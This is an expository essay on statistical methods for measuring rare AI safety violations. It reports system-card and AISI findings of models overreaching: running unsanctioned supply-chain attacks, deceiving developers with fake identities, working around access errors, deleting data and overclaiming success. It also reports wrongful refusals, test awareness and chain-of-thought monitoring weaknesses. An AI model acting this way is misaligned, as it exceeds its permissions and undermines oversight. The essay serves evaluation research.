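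Developers now routinely report both the violation rate on harmful requests and the wrongful refusal rate on harmless ones. Anthropic's August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 includes both tests, and the violation rate fell from 2.73% for Opus 4 to 1.24% for Opus 4.1. For Opus 4.5, released later that year, Anthropic measured a violation rate of 0.22% and a wrongful refusal rate of 0.23%. The wrongful refusal rate was 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

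The two rates for Opus 4.5 are almost equal, but they could produce very different numbers of violations and wrongful refusals. If 1,000 out of a million requests were harmful, the model would commit about 2 violations and wrongly refuse about 2,300 harmless requests. The refusal figure is an overestimate for ordinary traffic, because Anthropic's harmless test requests were about potentially sensitive topics, but wrongful refusals would probably still be more common than violations. Whether they are also the bigger problem depends on how serious the violations are, since refusing a thousand chemistry questions may be acceptable if it prevents one serious attack but not if it only prevents one rude joke.

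A model can improve on one rate and get worse on the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 does, but also refuses more harmless ones. Judged by the violation rate alone, this would be a clear improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on both rates over its two predecessors, which is stronger evidence that the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and not just more cautious.

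Neither rate measures how good the answers are. Goh and colleagues make this point about safety scores in general, and it also applies to a model that answers every harmless question vaguely.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, includes a test that comes unusually close to real use. The company took 54,218 past tasks from employees who used Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, had a model generate a new last turn, and used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor then rated each result for misaligned behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

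Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063% of tasks), and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Flags at severity 1 or 2, which include overclaiming success, were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Both models continued the same conversations, so differences in the prompts can't explain the gap between the models.

However, the tasks are not a random sample of what people do with Codex. They all came from OpenAI's staff, involved at least one tool call, and used files that OpenAI could reconstruct. OpenAI says the results are more useful for judging risks inside the company than for measuring safety outside it. The method also replaces only the last turn, so other models wrote the earlier ones. It wouldn't detect trouble that Astra would have caused by steering the conversation somewhere else at the start.

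The monitor that flagged violations may also make mistakes, and the card gives no error rate for it next to these counts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 3 harmless tasks in 10,000 would produce about 16 false flags, almost half of Astra's total. The monitor also judged the models by their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so some of the drop from 73 to 34 could come from violations that became harder to detect. OpenAI doesn't quantify this effect, and the drop may well be mostly real.

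For the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI reports the share of conversations in which the model's response and actions do not violate OpenAI's safety policies. It runs these tests without the additional safeguards used in the finished product. It also warns against comparing the scores with those in earlier system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The card does not reproduce the conversations, so outsiders cannot audit them as Chouldechova and colleagues audited the 160 published prompts. Such an audit matters more for a private set, because nobody outside OpenAI can notice a harmless question in it.

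Anthropic's system cards also show how much a violation rate depends on the product around the model. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate on single harmful requests was 2.02% through the API, the interface for developers, and 0.83% on the claude.ai website. Opus 5 also did better on the website, which Anthropic attributes to safety instructions in the website's system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company released one model under two names in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Users of the two versions can get different outputs for the same request, so a violation rate for "the model" would be ambiguous.

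### A test that reverses the ranking

OpenAI concludes from its own tests that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Astra did worse than Sol in a test that AISI published later that month on supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people's systems depend on. Nobody had asked the models for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of their task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the older GPT-5.5.

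According to OpenAI, the model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated all tool responses, so no real system was at risk. The tests ran without the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the 29.2% rate is for the model alone, not the product.

The table sets this result beside four of OpenAI's tests.

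| Situation | What counts as a violation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work task in which the model has just met a warning or access error | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard cybersecurity problem with an unauthorised shortcut planted nearby | A substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Workplace apps with ambiguous instructions and a policy on when to ask the user | Any of several harmful outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
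| Past coding tasks from OpenAI staff | A flag at severity 3 or higher | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| AISI's simulated exercise | A completed out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The rows differ in their prompts and in what they count, so averaging them would be meaningless. But all five concern a model doing more than it has permission to do, and Sol does worse in four.

AISI's result may partly reflect ability, since a model has to be quite capable to complete such an attack, and Sol may have tried and failed more often. Ability probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities, including using fake identities to deceive developers, more often than the older models did. Another possibility is that Astra learned to respect the kinds of barrier in OpenAI's tests but not to stay in scope when no barrier is visible. OpenAI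 built several of those tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have memorised them, but they could still resemble its training more than AISI's exercise does. The published results don't show which explanation is right, but they do rule out the claim that Astra is safer than Sol in every situation.

Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. According to OpenAI's account of AISI's work, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the stated scope did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when it ruled out internet access more explicitly. These figures must come from different runs than the 29.2%, or from a different way of counting. The thirtyfold drop suggests that clear instructions prevent most of these attacks. An evaluator can therefore get almost any rate between 0.4% and 12% by choosing how clearly to state the scope. To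 estimate a rate for real use, the evaluator would have to know how clearly real users state the scope.

The simulated user's replies can also affect the measured rate. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A user who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, though a user who was asleep might have had the same effect as the automated reply. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the choice of reply could not have affected their rates.

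OpenAI's workplace test shows a similar effect on a comparison between models. Without the policy on when to ask the user, Sol caused a harmful outcome in 18.8% of tasks and Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Because the policy reduced Sol's rate more, the rate went from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

### When a model recognises the test

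A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or more carelessly because it believes that nothing is at stake. Evaluators can measure part of this by counting how often the chain of thought mentions being tested, although this misses cases in which a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being tested 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so openly stated suspicion doesn't explain its lead. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own artificial scenarios: 41.1% for Astra at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and 50.6% for Astra at the highest setting.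 Because of these rates and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Test awareness also makes the high rate in AISI's exercise hard to interpret. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and if it attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they went out of scope, so a model may believe it is in a test when its targets are real.

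## How many outputs are needed to show that violations are rare?

A model that breaks a requirement in one of every 3,000 outputs, on average, has a 37% chance of producing no violations in a sample of 3,000. An evaluator who finds no violations in a sample of that size therefore can't conclude that the model never commits one. We assume for now that the scorer makes no mistakes and that the prompts come from the distribution of interest, to isolate the role of chance.

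### When the test finds nothing

If the outputs are independent and the violation rate is r, the probability of finding no violations in n outputs is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. For large n, the solution is close to a formula that statisticians call the rule of three:

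95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

If none of 3,000 outputs contains a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%. A service that sends a million responses a day could still produce about 1,000 violations a day. To lower the bound to one violation a day, the evaluator would need about three million outputs without a violation.

Tests of agents rarely come close to such numbers, because each run is slow and expensive. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined. Even if those runs had been independent, the upper bound on the five models' average rate would be 6.6%. That is above GPT-5.6 Sol's measured 3%, so the exercise doesn't show that these five were safer than Sol.

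A test that allows no violations also fails many good models. Suppose a company wants an upper bound of 0.1%, and its model's true rate is 0.02%, a fifth of that. With 3,000 outputs, the model has a 45% chance of producing at least one violation and failing. The company can allow a few violations if it samples more outputs.

| Violations allowed | Outputs needed for an upper bound of 0.1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.02% passes |
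|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 75% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 93% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 98% |

The company has to choose a row before the test starts. If it begins with 3,000 outputs and moves down the table each time the model fails, a bad model gets several chances to pass, and the bound no longer holds with 95% confidence.

### Intervals around a measured rate

When a test does find violations, the evaluator can report a binomial confidence interval for the violation rate. The lower limit of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is the rate at which the chance of finding at least that many violations is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of finding that many or fewer is 2.5%. For 3 violations in 3,000 outputs, the measured rate is 0.1% and the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. For 30 violations in 30,000 outputs, the measured rate is the same but the interval is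 narrower, from 0.07% to 0.14%.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score, which for yes-or-no verdicts is:

standard error = √( r(1 − r) / n )

The 95% interval is then the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When violations are rare, the formula is also unreliable in much larger tests. For 3 violations in 3,000 outputs, it gives an interval from −0.01% to 0.21%, which includes impossible negative rates. For no violations, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is certain to be zero.

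The precision of an estimated violation rate depends mainly on how many violations the test finds. The margin of error, as a fraction of the rate, is roughly 2 divided by the square root of that number, so an evaluator needs about 100 violations to know the rate to within 20% of its value. If one output in 10,000 is a violation, finding 100 takes about a million outputs.

By this standard, OpenAI's replay of 54,218 Codex tasks was large enough for its main comparison. GPT-6 Astra's 34 severe flags give an interval from 0.043% to 0.088%, and Sol's 73 give one from 0.106% to 0.169%. If the tasks were independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But even if Astra had received no flags, the upper bound would have been one in 18,000, which is a high rate for violations such as deleting a customer's database.

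OpenAI gave both models the same tasks, which can make a comparison more precise. Miller recommends computing the difference between the models' scores on each question, then the standard error of those differences. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, the effect of question difficulty largely cancels out. When the models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half. The gain is small if the models fail on different questions, which is quite possible when both rarely fail.

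### Ten outputs to the same prompt

All of these calculations assume independent outputs. Repeated outputs to one prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed, but not when the prompt is chosen at random, because some prompts are riskier than others. If the first output is a violation, the prompt is probably a risky one, and the second output is more likely to be a violation too. An evaluator who wants the rate over all prompts therefore learns less from a second output to the same prompt than from an output to a new one.

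Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ. Here it equals the variance of p(x) over prompts divided by r(1 − r), where p(x) is again the probability that one output to prompt x is a violation. If every prompt carries the same risk, like those of model A in the earlier example, ρ is 0. If each prompt either always or never produces a violation, as with model B, ρ is 1. For N prompts with k outputs each:

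design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

effective number of outputs = N × k / design effect

Suppose an evaluator draws 10 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 10,000 outputs carry as much information about the violation rate as about 1,820 independent ones. Drawing more outputs per prompt hardly helps, because the effective number of outputs cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 2,000 here. Drawing one output for each of 10,000 prompts would give 10,000 independent outputs.

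This also changes the bound from the rule of three. If none of the 10,000 outputs is a violation, treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.03%, while using the effective number gives roughly 0.16%. But the evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test without violations, because every output has the same verdict. The evaluator can instead use a value from a similar test, or count prompts rather than outputs. None of the 1,000 prompts produced a violation in ten attempts, so the at-least-one-in-ten rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The violation rate can't be higher than that rate, so 0.3% is a safe bound whatever ρ is.

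Different prompts can also be related. Miller reports results for Anthropic models on three tests of ability. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. Safety tests built from templates also contain groups of related prompts. GovTech Singapore's 33,600 altered prompts are 21 versions of each of 1,600 basic prompts, and with ρ = 0.5 they would give about as much information as 3,100 independent prompts.

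For large tests, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much scores within each group move together. For repeated outputs, it is enough to average the verdicts for each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that clustered standard errors also fail on small tests. It identifies no ready-made classical method for such data and uses a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

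Lowering the temperature reduces noise by making repeated outputs agree more often, but the violation rate depends on the sampling settings. Miller therefore advises against it unless evaluators want to study the model at the lower temperature.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Repeated outputs are more useful when the aim is to estimate p(x) for individual prompts. Two prompts may both produce no violation in a single output, although one has a risk of one in a hundred and the other a risk of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues use such differences to forecast what will happen with many more prompts than they test. They call p(x) the elicitation probability, and their method has four steps:

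1. Draw m prompts and estimate p(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), which spreads out very small probabilities and rises as p(x) rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, with n much larger than m, and convert it back to a probability.

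The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which log S(ψ) is approximately linear at the high end. They support this assumption partly by analogy to training, where a model's error falls predictably with more computation, but mostly by how well the line fits.

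For example, suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The ten riskiest run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the line puts the risk at 10^−6 at the 1% mark and 10^−4 at the 0.1% mark. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as prompts become ten times rarer. Because the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a risk of about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, even though no prompt in the test had a risk much above 0.01%.

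The example also shows how sensitive such a forecast is to the position of the line. If the upper end of the line had been at 0.004% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.4% instead of 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models from 2024. In the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For most measurements, a violation was one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could compute its probability from token probabilities without sampling. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The alternative method in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores, not only the highest ten. Errors are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecasts were off by a factor of ten on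 average.

| Forecast | Error of the method | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with a risk above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one violation (up to 500,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest risk, the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimating is safer than underestimating in a safety forecast, but the method gives no interval, so a developer who sees one forecast can't tell whether it is one of the accurate ones.

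It did much better in two other experiments, where the probabilities were larger. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted an output as a violation if it contained a telling keyword. The average error for the highest risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different system prompts. The error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, or 0.19 in the cases that matter most, where no tested system prompt had made the model favour the bad answer. The paper acknowledges that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does as an agent.

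All of these results assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the prompts in the test, an assumption that fails when users adapt their prompts to the model. They also assume that the line is already straight among the ten riskiest prompts. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger that works in a completely different way, a sample of 1,000 gives no sign of it. The longest forecasts went from 100 prompts to 90,000, a factor of 900. Nobody has checked the method over a factor of a million, such as from 1,000 prompts to a billion.

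### Probabilities too small to sample

Some violations may be unacceptable even at a rate of one in a billion. To bound a rate at that level with the rule of three, an evaluator would need three billion outputs without a violation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods that need far fewer runs, on models small enough that they could check the estimates. They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as strings of random Python tokens. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's most likely next one. By running each model on 4.3 billion random prompts, they found tokens for which this happens with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs.

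One approach is importance sampling. The evaluator draws prompts from an altered distribution Q, in which the event is common, and gives each prompt a weight to correct for the change. If D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of prompt x under the original and the altered distribution, then:

violation rate = E[ v × D(x) / Q(x) ], with x drawn from Q

Suppose the prompts that trigger the event make up one in a million draws from D and one in ten draws from Q, and Q makes each of them more common by the same factor. Each then gets a weight of 1/100,000. In 1,000 draws from Q, the evaluator finds about 100 events, and the estimate is 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. Sampling directly from D would take millions of draws to find a few events.

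The difficulty is finding a suitable Q. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to estimate how changing an input token would affect the target token's score, then made tokens expected to raise that score more likely under Q. If Q almost never produces some of the prompts that trigger the event, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show that it is. Importance sampling is therefore at least as hard as finding adversarial prompts.

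Activation extrapolation is meant to avoid the search. The evaluator runs the model on ordinary prompts, records its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), and estimates how often activations would fall in the region that produces the event. Wu and Hilton's best version splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different prompts. This turns 65,000 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is correct only if the two parts vary independently.

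Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation in these tests, and both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation could be useful, because the probability of an event can be easy to estimate even when nobody can find an input that causes it. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Nobody can find an input that leads to a given output, but its probability can be calculated by treating the outputs as random.

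Importance sampling compares less favourably in Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. An evaluator who needs an estimate doesn't know the true probabilities, so could not make this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu found that, without it, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events.

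Parulekar and Liu propose a method based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of activations pass a first level, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, an event that requires passing six levels has a probability of one in a million. The evaluator only has to estimate probabilities of about a tenth, by generating new activations near those that passed the previous level. The splitting estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the recombination method, but they varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm, estimates that are usually too high may be preferable. Splitting also relies on an assumption about how activations are distributed, and some of its estimates were far too low where that assumption failed.

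Both papers tested tiny models and defined the event as a single token, which a developer could simply block. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters. For a fixed prompt, they drew answers from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. At that risk, 500 directly sampled outputs would contain no violation 95% of the time.

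However, the reference estimates came from 10,000 outputs per prompt, which would contain only one violation on average if the risk were one in 10,000. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the method is accurate for much smaller risks. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities and the ability to alter the model, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model. And a precise estimate for one prompt may not be a good guide to the risk for another, since even innocent rewording changed the risk by several orders of magnitude.

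In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to prompts instead of activations, so they need only the model's replies. Each round generates variations on the prompts that led to the worst behaviour so far. They tested ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got estimates from as few as 200 replies. The behaviours were excessively long replies and, for the open models, endless repetition. A program can measure both on a continuous scale, which splitting needs to identify the prompts that are getting closer to the event. It is less clear how to define such a scale for an insult or a leaked password.

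A formula generated the prompts by using the vocabulary of a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens. The distribution of prompts is therefore exact and reproducible, but no user's prompts follow it, and the estimates changed considerably when the researchers replaced the second model. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

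### Labelling where violations are likely

The number of outputs that people have time to read is often the main limit. A company may have 100,000 outputs from the right distribution and a scorer that makes mistakes, but only enough time for people to read 1,000 outputs. Suppose the human verdicts are correct. If violations are rare, a random sample of 1,000 outputs will contain only a few violations. The company can instead use stratified sampling, in which it sorts the outputs into groups using the scorer, has people label a random sample from each group, and scales up each result to the size of its group.

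Suppose the scorer flags 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs. People read 500 flagged outputs and find 200 violations, then read 500 unflagged outputs and find one violation.

| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 500 | 1 | 198 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,000** | **201** | **598** |

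The estimated violation rate is 0.6%, but a third of that comes from a single violation found in the unflagged group. Each labelled output in the flagged group represents two outputs, while each one in the unflagged group represents 198. If the readers had happened to miss that one violation, the estimated total would have been 400 violations instead of 598, and if they had found a second, it would have been 796. The 95% interval is about 370 to 430 violations for the flagged group and about 5 to 1,100 for the unflagged group. Reading the remaining 500 flagged outputs would remove the uncertainty about the flagged group but barely reduce the uncertainty in the total.

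It would be better to read more unflagged outputs. If the estimated rates are right, the best division of 1,000 labels is about 100 flagged and 900 unflagged outputs. The standard error of the estimated total would fall from about 198 violations to about 155, compared with 244 for a simple random sample. Most of the additional outputs would contain no violations, but reading them reduces the error in the unflagged group's rate, which is multiplied by 99,000 to estimate the total. The flagged group needs fewer labels because it is small and its rate is easy to estimate.

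Evaluators can also give every item its own chance of selection instead of using two groups. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The system measures the share of views that go to policy-violating content posted by users, rather than violations in a language model's outputs. An item is more likely to be selected if it has more views or a higher risk score from the platform's safety models. To correct for this, the system divides each selected item's contribution to the estimate by the item's chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much.

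The risk score therefore affects which items get labels but doesn't decide whether they are violations. A poor score widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every item has some chance of selection. At the same labelling budget, samples drawn using the score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in the rate. It would be hard to label this many items with human readers, so nearly all the labels come from a language model, which the company checks against human verdicts.

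Unequal chances of selection have the same drawback here as in the worked example. An item with a low risk score and many views counts for a great deal if it turns out to be a violation, and Dobi and colleagues warn that a few such items can dominate a day's estimate when the rate is very low. Pinterest keeps the sampled items so that people can check the influential ones. Larger samples would not remove all of the day-to-day variation in the rate. For many policies, shifting topics and unreliable labels for ambiguous cases caused more of that variation than sampling error did.

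## What can decide automatically whether an output is a violation?

Showing that violations are rare usually takes more outputs than people can read, so a program has to judge most of them. Evaluators use four kinds of scorer.

| Scorer | How it reaches a verdict | Preferences it suits | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Fixed code checks the text or the record of actions | Format, length, forbidden strings, tool calls outside a permitted list | Misreads unexpected wording, in the same way every time |
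| Classifier | A trained network estimates the probability of a violation, and a threshold turns it into a verdict | Broad, stable categories with many labelled examples, such as toxicity | Applies the policy behind its training labels, even where the evaluator's policy differs |
| Reward model | A network trained on human comparisons gives a score | Qualities that are easier to compare than to define, such as tact | The score has no fixed zero, and it can rise with length |
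| Judge | A language model receives a written policy and an output, and writes a verdict | Policies that depend on context or change often | Missed exceptions, matches on surface wording, unusable verdicts |

### Rules

A rule gives the same verdict on the same output every time, and anyone can inspect the code to see why. But a rule can run as intended and still measure the wrong thing. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), for example, tried a program that searched replies for certain phrases. The program labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

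Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe a less obvious failure. They trained open models to reason in Greek and tested them partly on multiple-choice questions. The prompt required a final line with the chosen letter, but the scoring code searched the whole response and took the last option it found. If a model answered B and then explained why D was wrong, the code recorded D. This penalised wordy models, and in one test it made a fine-tuned model look 29.8 points better than it should have. The gap was about 18 standard errors, so a larger sample would only have made the wrong result look more certain. The gap disappeared once the code read the requested line first. A safety test can go wrong in the same way if its code searches for a dangerous instruction and finds it in a warning against it.

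Reading the requested line first doesn't help when the line is missing. One of the fine-tuned models left it out of 35% of its maths answers. The model scored 74.6% on all the maths questions but 92.2% on those where it had written the line. Some of that gap probably reflects formatting rather than ability, though the model may also have left out the line more often on hard questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend reporting how often the requested format was absent in any test that asks for one.

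The same code also misread numbers in Greek format, which uses a full stop to separate thousands, so it read 114.200 as 114.2. This affected only 5 of 1,100 maths answers, but no test in English would have revealed it.

### Classifiers and thresholds

To build a classifier, developers collect texts that people have labelled as violations or not, and train a network to predict the labels. For each new text, the network computes a number z and converts it into a probability:

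sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The evaluator then chooses a threshold above which an output counts as a violation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are violations, and a classifier gives the following results.

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Compliant outputs flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 50% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 80 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 80% | 4% | 69% |
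| 0.1 | 95 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 95% | 20% | 35% |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of violations that the scorer flags. The false positive rate is the share of compliant outputs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations. Lowering the threshold for flagging an output catches more violations but also produces more false alarms.

If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold for blocking outputs depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. Blocking an output that has probability p of being a violation is worthwhile when p × (harm of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm). If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.1. But counting the outputs flagged at that threshold would overestimate the violation rate, because the classifier flags 27.5% of the outputs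 when only 10% are violations. An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct the estimate.

Evaluators can't always choose the threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of safety filters, compares only final verdicts because many commercial filters, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, don't reveal their scores. Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers, offers a limited choice. Its third label, "Controversial", covers text whose classification may reasonably depend on context or policy, and users can count such text as a violation or not (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

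The training labels also determine which policy a classifier applies. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, where each conversation comes with its own rules, such as "Never use emojis". The classifier flagged 6 of 267 violations and no compliant conversations. The prompt contained the rules, but the classifier still applied its fixed categories of harm. We can infer little from this result about how well it detects harms in those categories.

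### Why a reward model has no fixed zero

It can be easier for people to say which of two replies is more tactful than to say whether either is tactful enough. Developers use such comparisons to train reward models, mainly as a training signal for other models. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, they usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, links the scores of outputs a and b to human choices:

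P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Both outputs answer the same prompt x. If people preferred a, training minimises this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every output to prompt x does not change the loss, because the constant cancels in the difference (r(x, a) + c(x)) − (r(x, b) + c(x)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, presents this as a formal result and concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device.

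For example, suppose two outputs to one prompt score 3 and 1, and two outputs to another prompt score −1 and −3. The model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring output in each pair 88% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores for the second prompt makes them 4 and 2, and the prediction is still 88%. If scores below zero count as violations, both outputs to the second prompt are violations before the change and neither is afterwards. Both sets of scores fit the human comparisons equally well, so the comparisons provide no evidence about which set is right.

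Training fixes a constant for each prompt, so a cut-off might happen to work, but the evaluator would need outputs labelled as violations or not to check. Comparing two models on the same prompts is safer, because the constants cancel in the difference between their mean scores.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for also asking people to compare outputs from different prompts, because such pairs tend to differ more. These comparisons would also fix the prompts' constants relative to one another. One constant for the whole scale would still be undetermined, so people would still have to decide where on the scale violations begin.

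*Safe RLHF* (2023) adds an absolute anchor by training a "cost model" on comparisons and on labels of safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out its loss, where a is the more harmful output and s is 1 for an unsafe output and −1 for a safe one:

loss = −log sigmoid(c(a) − c(b)) − log sigmoid(s_a × c(a)) − log sigmoid(s_b × c(b))

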